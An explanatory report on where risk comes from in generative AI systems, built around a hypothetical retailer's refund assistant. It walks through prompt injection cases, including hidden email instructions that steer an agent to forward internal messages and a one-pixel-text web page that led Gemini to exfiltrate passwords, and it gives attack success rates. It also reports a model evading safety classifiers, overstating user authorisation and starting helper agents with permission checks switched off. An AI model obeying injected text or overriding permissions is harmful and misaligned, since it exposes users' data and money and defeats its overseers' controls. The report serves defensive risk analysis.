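# Sources of risk in generative AI systems: design decisions, training processes and human misuse

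## What a generative AI system consists of and what counts as a source of risk

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known products, but companies also build the technology into search engines, programming tools and customer service desks, where it may also move money or change records. Harm can start with the people who design the system, the people who train the model inside it or the people who use it. Serious cases often involve more than one of these groups, which makes the failure hard to explain afterwards and even harder to predict. Finding the sources of risk in a particular system requires knowing what its parts are and who controls each of them.

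### How developers make and run a system

The core of the system is a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, images or other data. For text, the task is usually to predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct continuation becomes a little more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue almost any passage in many languages, but nothing in this procedure makes it check facts. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes confident falsehoods to this design, because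 the model's outputs approximate the statistical pattern of its training data and a probable sentence can be false.

Post-training comes next and shapes the model's behaviour. In fine-tuning, developers show the model example answers and adjust its weights so that its output becomes more like them. In reinforcement learning, they let it make many attempts at a task, give each attempt a score, called the reward signal, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Post-training turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions, declines some of them and keeps working on long tasks. It also makes the model more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these is to let a model use more computing power while it produces an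 answer. This does not change the weights, so whoever runs a finished model can still make it more capable.

A generative AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and user interface. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, give the example of ChatGPT, which combines a model (GPT-3.5 at first, then GPT-4) with a separate content filter to serve as a chatbot. Most instructions are in the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before a user's first message. It might specify which company the model answers for, what to decline and when to pass a case to a person. Tools connect the model's output to other software, so that a line of text can start a search, open a customer's record or pay out money. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter,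 a refusal learned in post-training, or a rule that a human must approve a payment. Any safeguard can fail, so developers combine them across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy that the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as defence in depth.

The organisation that develops the model, the provider, then decides how to release it. It can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse and cut customers off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter (open weights), after which nobody can recall them. The organisation that puts the model to use is the deployer. Provider and deployer are often different companies, in which case the provider has little idea what a given customer will connect to the model, and the deployer knows almost nothing about how it was trained.

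A hypothetical retailer rents a model from a provider to read the 100,000 emails that customers send each month, look up their orders and issue refunds. The retailer writes the system prompt and connects the order database and the payment tool. For the launch, it has decided not to make staff approve refunds before they are paid, because approval is slow. One employee is responsible for working out where this arrangement could go wrong and keeps a list of the sources of risk, one per line.

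### Risk, harm and risk source

In ordinary speech, a "risk" can be a danger, the chance of something bad or the bad thing itself, and a list of risks made without defining the word will mix all three. Gipiškis and colleagues use the definition in the EU's AI Act, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. NIST's definition is nearly the same, combining an event's probability with the size of its consequences. Under either definition, a small loss every day and a large loss once in ten years can amount to the same risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts a broader definition from international standards, the "effect of uncertainty" on an objective, but the definition based on probability and severity is easier to use when asking what might hurt whom.

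A harm is a negative event or development that damages people, property or the environment. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or with other factors. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that risk sources are therefore causally upstream of harms. Some sources are purely technical, and others are things that people do or fail to do.

In the retailer's case, a refund tool that pays without approval is a source of risk, while fraud is a type of harm. Chin describes risk as a chain from hazard to event to consequence, which fits the refund case well enough: the tool can pay without review (hazard), a customer falsely claims that a parcel never came and the model pays (event), and the retailer loses money (consequence). The same tool can cause losses without fraud, for instance when the model misreads an honest email and refunds the wrong order. Fraud can also happen without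 the tool, for instance through a dishonest employee. If the retailer had only a list of harms, such as "fraud, payment errors, privacy breaches", it would know what to worry about but very little about what to change.

The words "alone or with other factors" matter in this definition because some sources of risk are dangerous only in combination. A refund tool that needs no approval, for example, would do no damage if every customer were honest and the model never misread an email. An inadequate safeguard can also be a source of risk, and Gipiškis and colleagues note that some protective measures create risks of their own. An approval step that staff click through without reading could be worse than none if managers raise the refund limit because they believe someone is checking.

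The word "hazard" also causes confusion, because some safety standards use it for what others call a risk source. Gipiškis and colleagues treat the two terms as essentially the same concept. Chin distinguishes them, reserving "hazard" where he can for a model's capabilities, because the same capability may serve good or bad ends. The distinction, which he concedes is partly subjective, makes no difference in the retailer's case.

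### How NIST, the EU and MIT divide the sources

NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 describes risks by their source, as well as by other dimensions such as the stage of the system's life at which they arise and how quickly they materialise. Some risks come from the design, training or operation of the model itself. Many others, NIST writes, come from human behaviour, including abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing, whether "adversarial or not". Others result from interaction between a person and an AI system.

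Unsafe repurposing means using a system for a task it was not built for. For example, the retailer's staff might start asking the email assistant whether a toy is safe for a child with a latex allergy. They intend no harm, but nobody tested the assistant on that question. NIST's "adversarial or not" thus covers both deliberate misuse, where the user intends harm or wrongdoing, and careless use, where the user intends no harm but ignores the system's limits, for example by acting on unchecked output. The interaction category includes cases such as over-reliance, where people gradually stop checking a system's output because it is usually right.

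The profile also lists twelve risks, which NIST says it labels by outcome, object or source, rather than by source alone. "Environmental Impacts" (an outcome) therefore appears alongside "Value Chain and Component Integration" (a source, chiefly the use of other people's components without knowing what is in them). An auditor who works through the list will cover many risks but will mix up what happened with why it happened.

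NIST promised future revisions when it issued the profile, but as of June 2026 it had not published one. The page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the July 2024 text as the current generative AI profile. The page also said that the parent framework, version 1.0 of January 2023, "is being revised", and announced a concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin published in November 2026, covers incidents in what it calls "super intelligence (SI)" systems. It separates cyberattacks that target such systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The bulletin uses malfunction and unintended actions as categories in place of design and training, which suits people who must respond to an incident before they know its cause.

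The profile's division of risks by source has held up better than some of its judgements about how large those risks are. In 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine gives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The source of the risk was human misuse in both years, but the models had become more capable.

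The Safety and Security Chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, has an appendix that groups potential sources of risk into three lists. The first contains 14 capabilities, or things a model is able to do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, persuading or deceiving people, planning over long periods, using tools and recognising that it is being tested. The second contains 10 propensities, or what a model tends to do when it could do several things, including producing misinformation, showing discriminatory bias and being unreliable. The third contains 13 affordances and other sources. An affordance is what the set-up lets the model reach or do, such as its access to tools, the degree of human oversight and the number of users. The other entries describe the model's surroundings, including the number and motivation of malicious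 actors.

Capabilities and affordances are easy to confuse because tools appear under both. A model may be able to operate a payment system (a capability) without having access to one (an affordance). The refund requires both the capability, which came from the provider, and the affordance, which came from the retailer.

The Code is meant for providers of the most powerful models and for harm on the scale of whole societies, and it sets duties for the companies that sign it. A shop's refund losses fall far below that scale. The three lists still describe any generative system well, and they fit NIST's division when each item is sorted by the stage at which it is settled. Training mostly determines capabilities and propensities, while design and release determine affordances. People then act on all three. For example, a fraudster looks for a propensity to give way, a manager adds a tool, or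 a user gives the model a task beyond its ability.

The word "mostly" is needed because a system prompt can shift a model's tendencies without any training, and extra computing power at the time of use can make the model more capable. The Code therefore lists access to computing power as an affordance. Although the chapter applies to models and not to systems, under its recitals providers should consider, as far as they can foresee, the system architecture and other software that might incorporate the model.

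Human behaviour accounts for half of NIST's division but only a few of the Code's 37 entries, chiefly malicious actors and "inappropriate use". That is reasonable in a document for model providers, who do not choose their users individually, but the Code would be a poor guide for the retailer, who deals with those users by email every day.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), compiled by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, collects risks from existing lists and frameworks. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The repository's causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional (expected by whoever pursued the goal), and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Each criterion also has an "other"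 category for risks that the source documents described too vaguely or that span both options.

They could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks in this way:

| Question | Answers, as a share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Who caused it | AI system 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest unclear |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, both or unspecified 25% |

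These figures count what authors write about, not how often harm occurs, and Slattery and colleagues state that the repository captures neither likelihood nor severity. The total grows when frameworks are added, even if no new harm has occurred. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), for example, announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories in December 2025. The figures are also not specific to generative AI. Only 10 of the 74 documents focused explicitly on generative AI and 13 on large language models, while 27 did not define what kind of AI they meant. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in just 7 per cent of the frameworks, which more likely reflects when the frameworks were written than how safe such interactions are.

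The timing label records when a risk occurs, which may be long after the decision that caused it. A flaw that entered the model in training and costs a customer money a year later could count as "after deployment". The figures of 62 per cent after deployment and 13 per cent before it are therefore not by themselves a reason to concentrate on users and forget about training. Choosing where to intervene requires knowing when the decision was made as well as when the damage occurred. Slattery and colleagues make a related point when they advise developers that many supposed AI risks require human intervention during design, development or governance.

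### One case, several boxes

A weakness of all these schemes is that many real cases fit more than one category. NIST's parent framework of 2023 had already described AI risks as emerging from the interplay of technical factors with how people use a system and who operates it. A footnote to the later NIST profile groups its twelve risks more simply, into model failures, human misuse and effects on society, but data privacy appears in all three groups. Slattery and colleagues concede that sorting causes into human and AI is a simplification, since many risks arise from the interaction between the two. Their "other" category was partly meant to hold such cases, but the project's public website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now defines it only as "some other reason or ambiguous" and no longer mentions that interaction.

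Some sources of risk are outside the system. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a systematic review, identifies 50 sources, including market incentives, competitive pressure and the limits of governance as well as data and model capabilities. External sources usually cause harm through a more direct source. For example, the retailer left out the approval step because approval is slow and a competitor refunds in minutes. Chin, who surveyed the literature on catastrophic AI risk, found its categories "fairly subjective", which seems right.

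Four possible entries on the retailer's list show how the boxes work, though another reader could reasonably place at least two of them differently.

| Source | NIST | *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Slattery and colleagues | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool pays without approval | Design or operation | Affordance (tools, human oversight) | Human, unintentional, before or after deployment | The retailer |
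| The model gives way to customers who insist | Training | Propensity | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The provider; the retailer in part, through the system prompt |
| A customer claims refunds for parcels that arrived | Human misuse | Context (malicious actors) | Human, intentional, after deployment | Nobody entirely; the retailer can make it pay less |
| Staff stop reading the refund log | Human-AI interaction | Affordance (human oversight) | Human or other, unintentional, after deployment | The retailer's managers |

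A single bad refund could involve all four rows of the table. A customer lies, the model accepts the claim, the tool issues the payment and nobody reads the log. No single row is the correct category for that refund, so any count that assigns it to one depends on who classified it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes the MIT taxonomy among its classifications, and the same ambiguity applies there.

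The overlap does much less harm when searching for sources of risk. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend using lists of sources as checklists because safety engineers are fallible and a list makes them less likely to overlook something. If an employee finds the refund tool twice, once under design and once under oversight, the duplication wastes only a minute. It is worse to miss the tool entirely, which may happen if the employee looks only at the model because it is the part that seems new.

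The better argument for keeping the division is that different parties can change different things, as the last column of the table shows. The retailer can add an approval step this week, but only the provider can retrain the model, and the provider has no say over who reads the refund log. Neither company can make customers honest. If the employee writes down only "refund fraud", each company can reasonably assume that the other is dealing with it. The first line on the list therefore names both the refund tool that pays without approval and the retailer, which installed the tool and can change it.

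## Examining design decisions about access, tools and release

The refund tool went onto the retailer's list first because its danger was obvious. Most design decisions look harmless at the time, such as linking the system to the order database, letting it answer customers or contracting with one provider rather than another. To find these decisions, the employee needs an inventory of what the system can read, what it can change, what it can send out and who must approve its actions.

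### An inventory of access

The answers should come from the running system's credentials, tool settings and network rules, because design documents go out of date and some were wrong from the start. Developers have run safety evaluations without realising that the test machines could reach the internet.

For everything the system can read, the inventory should also note who can write to it. Even a company's own order database contains delivery notes and product reviews that customers typed. For the public hacking competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that let attackers write in such places, including the "message" and "review" fields of the data that a tool returns.

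For everything the system can change, it helps to know the largest effect a single action can have and whether anyone can undo it. Ways to send data out are easier to miss. For example, a system that can open web pages can also send data by writing it into the address it requests. The inventory should record whether approval comes from a person, a fixed rule in ordinary software or a second model.

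| Question | The retailer's assistant | Note |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Customer emails, order records | Anyone can write an email, and customers typed parts of the order records |
| What can it change? | Refund status, payments | The retailer cannot easily recover a payment |
| What can it send out? | Replies by email | A reply could contain another customer's details |
| Who must approve? | Nobody | Staff can read a log afterwards |

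*Risks of agentic systems*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), shows how to turn an inventory into a list of risks. It covers agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. Each risk links an element of the system to one of three failure modes (agent failure, external manipulation, or malfunction of a tool or resource) and then to at least one bad result, which GovTech calls a "hazard".

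The refund tool is exposed to all three failure modes. The assistant may fail on its own, as in GovTech's example of a customer service agent that refunds every complaint unchecked to raise its "resolution rate". Someone outside may manipulate the assistant. Or the payment service may time out after it has paid, so that the assistant tries again and pays twice. This double payment can happen even when the model reads the email correctly and the customer is honest.

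### Instructions and data in one channel

Well-written software keeps commands separate from data. When a web shop stores a customer's name, the database receives the command and the name separately, so it doesn't run a name that looks like a command. A language model has no such boundary. It receives the system prompt, the user's request and any tool results as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it computes its output from the whole sequence. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison on this point: "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

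Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train models to give the system prompt precedence over later text. This makes a model less likely to follow a stray instruction, but the precedence is only a learned tendency, and unusual text can overcome it. The developer also cannot train a model to ignore every request in the material it reads, because the retailer bought its assistant to act on requests in emails.

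In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize an inbox. Hidden text in one email asks the agent to send a month of internal messages to an outside address, and if the attack works, the agent forwards them. The attacker does not have to choose a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

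Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Each is common in ordinary software. Payroll programs hold private data, web browsers show untrusted content, and email programs send messages. Without untrusted content, an attacker has no way to give the agent instructions. Without private data there is little to steal, and without outside communication the data can't be sent to the attacker.

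Researchers have already exploited this combination in a real product. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in 2025 on Antigravity, Google's tool for writing software with AI. PromptArmor made a web page that looked like a technical guide and hid instructions on it in one-pixel type. Gemini, the model inside the tool, read the page, collected passwords and code from the programmer's files, and used its browser to send them to a malicious site. Although this was a demonstration, a real attacker could have used the same method.

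Willison's three properties concern data theft. If a tool can do something valuable by itself, such as pay money, an attacker needs only that tool and untrusted content. The retailer's assistant is exposed to both kinds of attack.

### How often the attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues ran their competition for three weeks with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the model a harmless task and let the participant write one piece of the material the model would read. An attack succeeded only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant had to write a fake marketing message that got the model to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

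About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successful attacks. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. However, that bound applies to the average attempt. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so an attacker who kept trying could expect to succeed eventually.

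Anthropic's September 2026 figures for Fable 5.1 show how much test results depend on the attacker. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, supplied the attacks for the first four tests below, and Anthropic built the browser test.

| Test | Attacker | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 | Not part of the test |
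| Coding, 40 scenarios | Software that had practised on the same scenarios, 200 tries each | 9.26% of tries, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of tries, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same, after longer and more varied practice | 56.87% of tries, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a screen, 14 scenarios | Software that had practised on the same scenarios, 200 tries each | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios |
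| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks first developed against an older Claude model, 10 tries each | 2.64% of tries, 10 scenarios | None |

The same model has a success rate of 0.1 per cent or 57 per cent, depending on how it is tested. Anthropic calls the stronger coding test highly permissive, which is fair, because real attackers rarely get to practise on the system they will attack and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Detection is less likely at the retailer, where the assistant handles so much mail unsupervised that a few dozen failed attempts would be easy to overlook.

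The high figure also stems from a safeguard against misuse. Fable 5.1 runs behind a classifier, a filter model that looks for attempts to use the system for hacking and sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64 per cent of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack occurred in those requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, although the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. The safeguard against misuse by users had made the system easier for outsiders to manipulate, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have found.

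Attack success rates reported at different times are also hard to compare, because the tests change. Anthropic had earlier reported that browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0 per cent of cases without added safeguards. For Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, VentureBeat reports 31.5 per cent without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The higher rate without safeguards was almost certainly due to a stronger attack, because the May figures also showed each generation improving on the last under the same attack. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 tries on Gray Swan's mixed test. The September card put it at 4.8 per cent, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and had started to include diversions to older models.

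Models have nonetheless become more resistant to prompt injection. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model was operating a screen, and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 tries. If every try had had the same independent chance, success would have been nearly certain by the thirtieth, so some tasks must have resisted every attempt. By September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 2,800 tries at the same kind of work. Other companies' models are further behind. On the mixed test, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2 per cent of the time against the best of them and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder. A deployer should assume that an injection will occasionally work and ask what it could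 then achieve.

### What the remedies cost

The surest remedy is to remove one of the dangerous properties. For example, a developer can withhold passwords from an agent that reads the open web, or block web access for an agent that handles private files. The agent then loses whatever function the removed connection served. An email assistant has to read email, so the retailer can address only the other two properties.

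Another design separates reading from acting. One model reads the untrusted email but has no tools, and can pass on only a few fixed fields, such as an order number and a reason chosen from a list. Ordinary software, or a second model that never sees the email, then decides what to do. An instruction hidden in the email cannot pass through a field that accepts only an order number. But the assistant can no longer handle unusual requests, such as a customer asking for half the order to be refunded and the rest sent to a neighbour. The design also does not protect against lies, because a sender can still give a false reason that is on the list.

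Filters preserve more of a system's flexibility. Anthropic uses probes to inspect what tools return before the model acts on it, and in some products adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. That is plausible for crude attacks, but an instruction that resembles normal business, such as a refund request in a refund system, could get past both.

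Filters also stop legitimate work. Anthropic's injection results don't include how much harmless material the probes flag, so they don't show the extent of this problem. Figures for its misuse filters give some idea. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters on Fable 5 sometimes catch harmless requests and that they act in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. If a shop received 100,000 emails a month and filters acted on 5 per cent of them, it would have to handle 5,000 emails another way.

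Human approval remains the simplest remedy for actions that matter. It adds delay and labor costs, and it works only if approvers keep reading and see the right information. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment in their competition because users tend to look only at an agent's final answer, while the full record of its actions is too long to check. Someone approving a payment should therefore see the payee and amount as the payment system holds them, not the assistant's summary.

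### Autonomy and permissions

Even without an attacker, a system that takes more steps between checks has more chances to go wrong. Suppose that a task has 50 steps and the system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

If a system completes each step of a 50-step task correctly 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, about 60 per cent of tasks will finish without error. That share rises to 95 per cent if reliability per step is 99.9 per cent, and falls to 8 per cent if it is 95 per cent. Small differences in reliability that hardly matter in a chatbot can therefore determine whether a long task is worth delegating.

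The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one. Real errors often come in clusters, for instance when a misread order number spoils the next ten steps. More tasks then finish without an error than the calculation predicts, but the failures are worse. Agents also notice some of their own mistakes. If the system in the example immediately corrected half of them, about 78 per cent of tasks would finish without a remaining error. An attacker makes outcomes worse than the calculation predicts, because injected errors tend to occur where they do most damage.

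When a system has more autonomy, people also discover its errors later. If someone checks only the finished task and starts again whenever it contains an error, getting an error-free result takes about 83 steps on average (50 divided by 0.605). Checking after every ten steps and repeating only the faulty ten reduces this to about 55, assuming the checks are perfect. But repeating steps helps only when someone can undo the work. Staff can rewrite a draft but may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted file. This is a reason to put checks directly before irreversible actions, even if that leaves long stretches of reversible work unchecked.

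The retailer's task takes perhaps five or six steps per email, so the 50-step calculation overstates the risk for any one refund. The retailer's risk comes from the number of emails. If the assistant makes a mistake that is rare overall but happens with every gift voucher, it will repeat that mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks at the log.

Permissions limit the damage a model can do, provided that something other than the model enforces them. If a system prompt forbids refunds above a certain amount, the model may misread the rule, or instructions injected through an email may override it. A limit in the payment system holds whatever the model produces. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or malfunctioning permission checks, sometimes by overstating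 what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Although these episodes made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task each time, they show that permissions are a weak safeguard if the model can switch them off.

Companies are nevertheless letting software approve more actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now defaults to "auto mode", in which the probes and the action classifier determine which steps may go ahead. This may well be safer than manual approval for a programmer who would otherwise click through hundreds of requests a day. But it moves the decision in the inventory's last row from the user to the provider, and a deployer who accepts the default has made a design choice, perhaps without noticing.

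### Hosted access or open weights

The provider's choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights determines what anyone can do after a fault comes to light.

| | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can watch for abuse across all customers | Each user sees only its own use |
| Withdrawal | The provider can cut off a customer or retire the model | Copies remain in circulation |
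| Alteration | Customers change only what the provider allows | Anyone can retrain the model, for better or worse |
| Outside scrutiny | Researchers test it on the provider's terms | Researchers can study the weights and repeat one another's tests |
| Independence | The customer depends on one supplier's prices and updates | The customer can keep a version or move it elsewhere |

The case for hosting rests on the first three rows. A provider that keeps the weights can give different people different safeguards and correct them later. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic also adjusted the safeguards between earlier versions, so that Fable 5.1 raised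 fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch and could look for security flaws in source code. None of this would work with published weights, because anyone who has them can remove the filter and train away the refusals, and criminals have a reason to do so.

The order of release decisions also matters, because a provider can start with hosted access and publish the weights later, but it cannot return to hosted-only access after publishing them. Waiting keeps both options open while the model's capabilities are uncertain. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) accordingly recommends that developers use structured access and staged release, among other controls, and check risks before each major decision to proceed.

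In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue for openness. Their paper came out of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, and several co-authors work for companies that publish models. They argue that access to a model's inner workings lets outsiders study and correct it. Even partial access helps, because some standard measures of a filter's accuracy need the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers, which hosted services often withhold. Open systems also leave developers in control of their own safety tools and protect them against unexpected changes to the model.

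Anthropic keeps its strongest models closed, but its 2026 system card contains good evidence for this view. Gray Swan, a specialist testing company, had mislabelled some earlier results because a default setting in Anthropic's service had changed, so that models used extended reasoning in tests meant to run without it. A retailer could certainly miss such a change too. Anthropic also now requires outside evaluators to leave its misuse classifiers on, citing security. The results do reflect what customers receive, but in the first coding test 95 per cent of the valid responses attributed to Fable 5.1 came from the older model. A user running their own copy of the weights would at least know which model had answered.

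The competition gives openness some further support. Both the most robust and the least robust of the 13 models were hosted ones, so keeping weights private does not by itself protect a model against injection. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open model, choosing ones that had not worked on any closed model. They gave the attacks on closed models to the models' developers and to government institutes in Britain and the United States. This is responsible practice, but it means most researchers cannot check the findings on closed models.

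Much of the disagreement about open release depends on an analogy with computer security. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a consensus that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often obtain such tools anyway. The analogy works when comparable tools are already available and defenders can use them to fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit. It works less well for a model far more capable than any already available, and badly for biological weapons, because the human body's weaknesses can't be patched as software can. Open release therefore seems right for models whose abilities are already widespread, while frontier models seem better suited to hosted access that is expanded in stages.

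The retailer has to choose between renting a hosted model and running an open one. An open model would keep customers' emails on the retailer's own computers and would not change suddenly. But the retailer would have to add and maintain filters, which François and colleagues note are included in most hosted services. Neither option would stop the assistant from paying refunds it shouldn't.

### The retailer's entries

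The employee now adds to the list that the assistant reads mail from anyone through the same channel as its instructions. The provider can make the model more resistant to injection, but the retailer connected the mailbox and decides what the model can reach from it. The new item belongs next to the first, the tool that pays without approval, because each makes the other riskier. An attacker who uses injection may be able to get a payment without making up a story about a lost parcel, as a dishonest customer must, or even placing an order.

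Several fixed rules in the retailer's software would narrow the gap without slowing down most refunds. The payment system could refund each order only once, to the original payment method, and for no more than the order's price. The database could show the assistant only the orders linked to the sender's address, and replies could go only to the address on file, so someone who forged the sender's address would receive nothing. Customers with expired cards, or those seeking refunds for gifts they had received, would have to wait for a member of staff.

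With those rules in place, a successful injection could get the attacker a refund on their own order, which is roughly what a successful lie could get them. The first line stays on the list because the assistant would still pay that refund without asking anyone.

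## Examining design decisions about how the system treats its users

Fixed rules in the payment system limit what the retailer's assistant can pay out, but not how it deals with customers, such as whether it accepts a complaint without checking it or gives in when a customer sends an angry email. The retailer also sets this behaviour, mostly through instructions in plain English, and can change it in an afternoon without altering the model's weights. Consumer chatbots and companion apps (chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners) have the same controls and several more, and most research on the effects of these controls concerns those products.

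### Controls outside the model

The system prompt influences every answer, and researchers use it to create different versions of one model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of a study published in *Science*, describes an experiment in which researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to treat a user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Few companies would write such a blunt instruction, but "be supportive" also pushes a model towards approval. Developers usually create a persona, meaning a name, a manner and sometimes a voice, through the same prompt.

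A memory feature stores parts of earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input in later ones. A stored note that a customer "was treated badly in March" can therefore affect every later reply to that customer, even if the note is false. For users who never open the settings menu, the default settings determine whether memory is on and which persona the system uses.

Age limits depend on knowing how old the user is, but children can easily enter a false date of birth. Estimating age from someone's writing produces errors, and checking identity documents means collecting sensitive data about everyone.

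Prompts to keep talking range from a suggested follow-up question to messages an app sends unasked. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that some companion apps go further and simulate distress when a user tries to leave. The user then feels responsible for the companion as well as attached to it, and both feelings make leaving harder. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described similar behaviour during ordinary conversations. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

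Designers choose which signs of distress the system should look for and what should happen when it detects them. The system might continue the conversation, show a helpline number, or hand over to a member of staff. A more sensitive detector misses fewer people in danger but interrupts more people who are merely sad.

| Control | What a reviewer should ask to see | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
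| System prompt | The full text that the model received in a real conversation, and a record of who changed it | Only a file from the design documents exists |
| Persona | Answers to the same questions with and without the persona | The persona agrees more, as well as sounding friendlier |
| Memory | Everything stored about a test user, and answers to the same question with and without that history | Users cannot see or delete the notes |
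| Defaults | The settings of a new account, and the share of users who change them | The least private option is on from the start |
| Age limits | What happens when testers enter a false age, and what changes for a minor | The only check is a tick box |
| Prompts to keep talking | Every message the system can send unasked, and a transcript in which the user says goodbye | The product team's main target is time spent |
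| Distress | Transcripts in which distress appears late in a long conversation, with counts of missed cases and false alarms | Testers only tried explicit statements in a first message |

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. On the social network X, it replies publicly when people tag it in a post. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic replies. In *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, Burke (2025) reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that some of the replies praised Hitler and that xAI was removing "inappropriate posts". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and sometimes made Nazi references unprompted.

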